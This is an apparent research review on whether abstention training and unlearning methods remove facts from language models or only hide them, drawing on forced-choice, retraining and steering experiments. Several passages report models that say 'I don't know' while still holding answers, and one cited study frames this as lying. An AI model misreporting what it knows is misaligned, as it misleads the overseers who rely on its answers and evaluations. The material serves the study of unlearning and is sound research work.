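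The researcher would then train separate copies of the abstaining model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and test them in the same way as a copy with no further training. That last copy would provide the starting score that the DPO experiment lacks. Never-known questions would again control for guessing.

The results would be plotted as right answers against training examples. Suppose the original model answered 95% of the test questions correctly, and a model without the facts would guess 5% correctly. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly as training makes it more willing to answer. It assumes the model becomes equally willing to answer whether the fact was suppressed or lost.

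| Test questions the model now answers | Right, if all are suppressed | Right, if 60% are suppressed and 40% lost | Right, if all are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 29.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 53.1% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 59% | 5% |

The level at which the curve flattens would indicate how many answers remain, and the number of examples needed to reach it would indicate how firmly the model was withholding them. If the model also answered more of the never-known questions correctly, some of the apparent recovery would be due to better guessing.

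The choice of training examples also matters. Training only on answers may teach the model to answer everything, which is useful for finding out what it still knows but is a poor way to repair it. A second set of runs could add questions whose answers the original model never knew, with "I don't know" as the target. A third could use the same number of solvable arithmetic problems, since *AbstentionBench* suggests that even unrelated training can make a model abstain less.

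A more recent version of this experiment could use the fine-tuned models that Thakur and colleagues tested on Minecraft questions. They found that abstention training had moved these models along the existing trade-off between attempting answerable questions and declining unanswerable ones, without improving that trade-off. Recovery training might only move them back. If the 3B model regained its starting model's accuracy on the answerable questions it had declined, then the ability was still there or had come back quickly. For the repair to be worthwhile, the model would also have to keep declining most of the unanswerable questions, which its starting model did not do.

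## When does training a model to say "I don't know" remove the answer itself?

Training a model only to say "I don't know" usually seems to hide the answer without removing it. The most direct evidence comes from research on unlearning, which aims to make a model lose particular facts, such as personal data that someone has asked a company to delete. Several unlearning methods teach the model to abstain on questions about those facts. These methods have failed if the answer survives, so unlearning researchers look for hidden answers more thoroughly than most researchers who study abstention.

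### Separate objectives for declining and forgetting

Chen and colleagues designed their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation, for models that take images as well as text. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on facts about 500 invented people, each with a photograph and a biography. They then tried to remove the facts about 5% of these people.

One of their three training objectives teaches the model to decline. As in Li and Gu's method, the model writes replies and learns to match a frozen copy's next-token probabilities. Here, Chen and colleagues instruct the copy that it has no information about this person. But if a reply already contains "Jasper", the copy tends to continue with "Norwood", which would reteach the name, so they set the copy's probability for such tokens to zero.

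Another objective lowers the probability of the answer itself. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it applies only to the tokens of the name. For each of these tokens, it minimises

−(2/β) log σ(−β[log π − log π₀]),

where π and π₀ are the token's probabilities in the current model and in the original, σ is the same function as in the DPO formula, and β is 0.4. The loss falls as the token becomes less likely than it was originally. The push weakens as this happens, so training does not keep driving the probability down at full strength.

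The remaining objective preserves the model's answers about everyone else.

Chen and colleagues checked for hidden answers by asking each of 120 multiple-choice questions about the targeted people twice, once normally and once with an instruction to output only a letter from A to D. They also tested versions trained without one of the objectives, and two controls that left the original model's weights unchanged. All figures in the table are percentages.

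| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Right, ordinary question | Right, forced choice | Right about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.67 | 64.17 | 59.79 |
| All three objectives | 5.00 | 15.83 | 62.33 |
| Without lowering the answer's probability | 42.50 | 50.00 | 49.18 |
| Without training to decline | 53.33 | 58.33 | 60.17 |
| Original, told to reply "I don't know" | 0.00 | 43.33 | – |
| Original, steered towards "I don't know" | 0.00 | 45.83 | – |

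The version trained to decline, but not to lower the answer's probability, scored 4.1 out of 5 for acknowledging in open-ended replies that it lacked the information. On multiple-choice questions, however, it picked the right option half the time, twice the 25% expected from guessing. By the guessing formula, it could still identify about a third of the answers, compared with just over half for the original model.

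Even that drop may not be forgetting. Forced-choice accuracy also fell by 18 and 21 points in the two controls, which can't have forgotten anything. Pressure to abstain can evidently change which answer a model picks even when it has to pick one. The version trained mainly to decline also became about 11 points less accurate on questions about other people, so some of its loss may be general damage.

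A model trained to lower the answer's probability but not to decline almost never gave the right answer in open replies and tended to make up another one, but when given options, it still chose the right one 58.33% of the time. Each objective by itself mostly hid the answers instead of removing them, and it isn't clear why the combination removed so much more.

### Can a model score too low?

With all three objectives, the model got 19 of the 120 forced-choice questions right, fewer than the roughly 30 expected from blind guessing. A score below chance can itself reveal information about the answers, because someone who knew that the model's first choice was usually wrong could discard it and guess among the other three.

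Here that trick would raise accuracy only to about 28%. The right answer was the model's first choice on 19 questions, its second on 36, its third on 36 and its last on 29, so reversing the ranking wouldn't help either. Part of the low score came from the model's preference for options in certain positions. When Chen and colleagues rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, accuracy averaged 27.71%, compared with 56.04% for the original model. By the guessing formula, the model could still identify about 4% of the answers, down from 41%.

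Another of their tests shows that many answers survived this apparently near-complete removal. On reworded questions with altered photographs of the same people, the model was right 40.00% of the time, compared with 60.83% before unlearning. Its open replies also overlapped with the reference answers almost as much as before (0.329, compared with 0.354, on a scale from 0 to 1). Rewording alone left multiple-choice accuracy at 3.89%, so the altered photographs probably made the difference. The model may have learned partly to react to particular pictures.

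Results on the altered questions varied between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 41.67% to 35.83%, while Qwen3-VL-4B's fell from 49.17% to 7.50%. Chen and colleagues ran their ranking checks only on the 8B model, so the 4B model may have been either avoiding the right options or declining to choose. They also did not test whether further training would bring the answers back.

### Training towards "No idea"

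*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports much more durable forgetting with a method called JensUn, which has no separate objective for lowering the answer's probability. The researchers tried to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 100 facts that it could have learned from ordinary text. The facts cover five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland). JensUn trains the model to answer each question about these facts with "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. A second loss term keeps the model's probabilities close to the original model's on 400 questions about related events.

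What distinguishes JensUn is its loss function, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far apart two probability distributions *P* and *Q* are by comparing each with their average, *M*:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here *P* is the model's distribution over next tokens, and *Q* puts all its probability on the next token of "No idea". Ordinary supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimising KL(*Q*, *P*) directly.

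The two losses have very different gradients early in training. If the model gives the target token probability *q*, the total size of the gradient on its output scores is 2(1 − *q*) for the ordinary loss and *q*(1 − *q*) log[(1 + *q*)/*q*] for JensUn. At *q* = 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. At *q* = 0.5, they are 1 and 0.27. The ordinary loss therefore has its largest gradient when the model is least likely to output "No idea". The term that preserves other answers has no gradient at the start of training, because the model hasn't changed yet. Singh and colleagues argue that this imbalance causes lasting damage, which JensUn avoids by starting with small gradients.

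A comparison of JensUn with the ordinary loss fits this argument. An AI judge compared each trained model's replies to general requests with the original model's, on a scale where 0.5 means equally good. The model trained with JensUn scored 0.48, and the one trained with the ordinary loss scored 0.36.

Singh and colleagues also made the test of forgetting stricter. They wrote 15 rewordings of each question and asked each one alone and after three other questions with their answers. A fact counts as forgotten only if every reply is wrong. This worst-case scoring raised the original model's accuracy by 31 points, to 76%. Lucky guesses should have little effect on the score, because the answers are specific names, dates and places.

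By this measure, JensUn brought accuracy down to 0% and the ordinary loss brought it down to 1%. However, a model that always writes "No idea" would also score 0%, whatever it still knew and however many ways it was asked. Retraining gives better evidence of what a model still knows. Singh and colleagues retrained the models on either 200 general-knowledge questions or the 400 related questions, neither of which included the targeted facts.

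| Training towards "No idea" | Targeted facts recalled | After retraining on general knowledge | After retraining on related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, 200 updates | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| Ordinary loss, 400 updates | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| JensUn, 200 updates | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 updates | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Abstention research lacks a recovery experiment, but the ordinary-loss results come close to one. The model had learned to say "No idea" about facts it knew. Retraining it on other facts restored between half and two-thirds of its original worst-case accuracy, so the recovered answers must still have been in the model.

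A model trained with JensUn mostly failed to recover the answers, even when Singh and colleagues retrained it on the targeted questions about two of the five subjects. After 1,000 updates, the model recalled 9 of the 60 facts about the other three. If a shared tendency to abstain had been hiding all 100 facts, retraining on 40 of them should have restored more of the other 60.

JensUn also made the model decline some questions about related events. Of 4,000 replies to the 400 related questions, 4.2% were abstentions or meaningless repetitions of the abstention wording. The rate was 0.5% for questions about other space missions and 9.0%, the highest reported, for questions related to the Cod Wars. These rates probably understate the problem, because training had used the same 400 questions to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. On 100 related questions not used in training, accuracy fell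 from 60.1% to 56.0%.

### Why the results differ

The two groups agree more than their headline results suggest. In both experiments, using an ordinary loss to train a model to decline left many answers in place. Forced choice revealed this in one experiment and retraining in the other. Chen and colleagues' objective for declining also uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it resembles Singh and colleagues' ordinary loss more than JensUn. It is still unclear whether JensUn removes answers or hides them more firmly.

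JensUn's loss function may matter, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Singh and colleagues tuned each method separately and used a learning rate for JensUn more than three times as high as for the ordinary loss. Their optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels out the overall size of the gradients, so JensUn may have moved the weights further despite its gentler loss. Longer training also made JensUn's effect more durable, cutting recall after retraining on related questions from 23% to 3%, but it made no difference with the ordinary loss.

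A strongly suppressed answer could resist retraining as much as a lost one does, so this resistance doesn't show that the answer is lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then stopped following some of its rules during fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning made the rules slower to relearn. The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than a new network needed to learn them from scratch, because retraining first had to undo the suppression.

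The kind of fact probably contributes too. Singh and colleagues chose obscure facts, which were much less predictable for the original model than facts about celebrities. When they used JensUn on ten famous people in another model, worst-case accuracy fell from 78.6% to 6.1% on direct questions and from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank questions. With twenty people, it fell only to 16.9% and 20.4%. They report no retraining results for these better-known facts. Chen and colleagues' invented people were new to their model, so earlier exposure to public text can't explain why the model retained those answers.

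The largest gap in the evidence is in the tests. Singh and colleagues did not report a forced-choice test, and their score doesn't distinguish an abstention from a wrong answer. A JensUn model that could still pick "Bridget Bishop" from a list as the first person executed at Salem, but kept answering "No idea" after retraining, would get the same score as one that had forgotten the name.

Other unlearning studies suggest that the conclusion can depend on the test. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with models that never learned the facts. Many unlearned models matched the comparison models on the wordings used in training but revealed the facts under new ones. This test ruled out 77% to 87% of the models produced by methods that directly train against particular replies. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions requiring several reasoning steps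 often recovered unlearned facts more easily than direct questions did. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning mainly suppressed the usual sentence around an answer and left the key name largely intact.

Steering can also bring answers back. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) used preference training to make models favour "I don't know" over correct answers to questions about invented authors. Steering with a single direction recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. They obtained the direction without using the unlearned data, so the direction is unlikely to have supplied the answers.

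### Declining in one format and answering in another

A model can also learn to decline open questions while answering multiple-choice questions about as accurately as before. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decline questions about hazardous biology. The model then declined 15.0% of open questions, up from 5.9%, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 71.09% to 70.70%. If the training had erased the answers to the additional 9% of questions, leaving the model to guess, accuracy should have fallen by about 4 points.

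The model's tendency to decline did not carry over to multiple-choice questions. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model picked it on 9.8% of the questions, compared with 12.1% before training. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model trained to decline could still pick many of the right answers. However, the training replies that Gu and colleagues give as examples are safety refusals. This makes the result weaker evidence about abstention, because learning to refuse a topic need not make a model unsure of the facts.

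Gu and colleagues also treat it as a sign of dishonesty when a model says it doesn't know and then backs down. After a model declined to answer, they asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and counted "No" or "not sure" as backing down. The Llama model maintained its position only 35% of the time. But "No" could also mean "No, I don't know", and the follow-up didn't ask for the answer itself.

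Their own results show that a model's "I don't know" can be unstable even without hidden knowledge. They took another model, from which an earlier unlearning method had largely removed the targeted knowledge, and trained it to decline. It declined 63% of the questions at first, but kept declining when asked again on only 26% of all the questions. An unstable "I don't know" can simply mean that the model has learned the reply poorly.

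Another test replaces "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence to check whether a model that chose it was expressing uncertainty. One unlearning method lowers the probability of the original answers without specifying what should replace them. A Llama model trained this way chose "I don't know" on 71.0% of the questions when it was always the last option, and chose "I like the weather in California" on 71.1% when that sentence took its place. In a separate comparison with shuffled options, models trained by this method chose each sentence at about the rate expected by chance. The Llama model was badly damaged, but counting only its "I don't know" choices would have made it look cautious.

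### What carries over to abstention fine-tuning

Unlearning targets known answers more directly than abstention fine-tuning does. It trains the model to say "I don't know" in place of answers that it knows and the developer wants removed, whereas abstention fine-tuning keeps the correct answers as targets for known questions and produces false abstentions as a side effect. If unlearning still leaves many known answers in the model, abstention fine-tuning should usually leave more.

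In preference training, Xiang and colleagues marked the right answer as the worse reply, so this directly lowered its probability relative to "I don't know". In Cheng and colleagues' pairs for unknown questions, the worse reply was a wrong answer, so those pairs did not train the model to make a right answer less likely.

Under Cheng and colleagues' strict threshold, "I don't know" also replaces the answers to some questions the model usually gets right, which weakens this argument. Supervised fine-tuning on those questions looks much like unlearning with an ordinary loss. If abstention fine-tuning removes any answers directly, it most likely removes these, and it may also harm the answers to the known questions most similar to them.

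The unlearning results don't rule out that abstention fine-tuning can also damage facts by accident. Singh and colleagues targeted 100 facts, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained on nearly 79,000 questions for up to ten passes. JensUn also tries to preserve the model's full probability distribution on other questions. Training on one correct answer per known question is a weaker safeguard, but it still trains the model to keep answering. When Chen and colleagues removed the objective that preserved other answers, their model declined every question about the people it was supposed to remember, much like the models that collapse into constant abstention.

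The low rate of false abstention with JensUn probably won't carry over either. Its 100 targeted questions concern five recognisable subjects, so a model can learn to say "No idea" mainly when one of those subjects comes up. Unknown trivia questions share no subject, so the model has to learn a much less obvious boundary. The same known question may fall on either side of that boundary, depending on how the developer labels the training set.

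Chen and colleagues' controls suggest also giving the forced-choice test of abstaining models described earlier to the original model, with an instruction to reply "I don't know". In their experiment, that instruction lowered accuracy by about 21 points without changing any weights. A fine-tuned model whose accuracy fell by a similar amount would therefore not necessarily have forgotten anything. A much larger fall, with the options rotated, would be a reason to suspect that some of the answers were gone.
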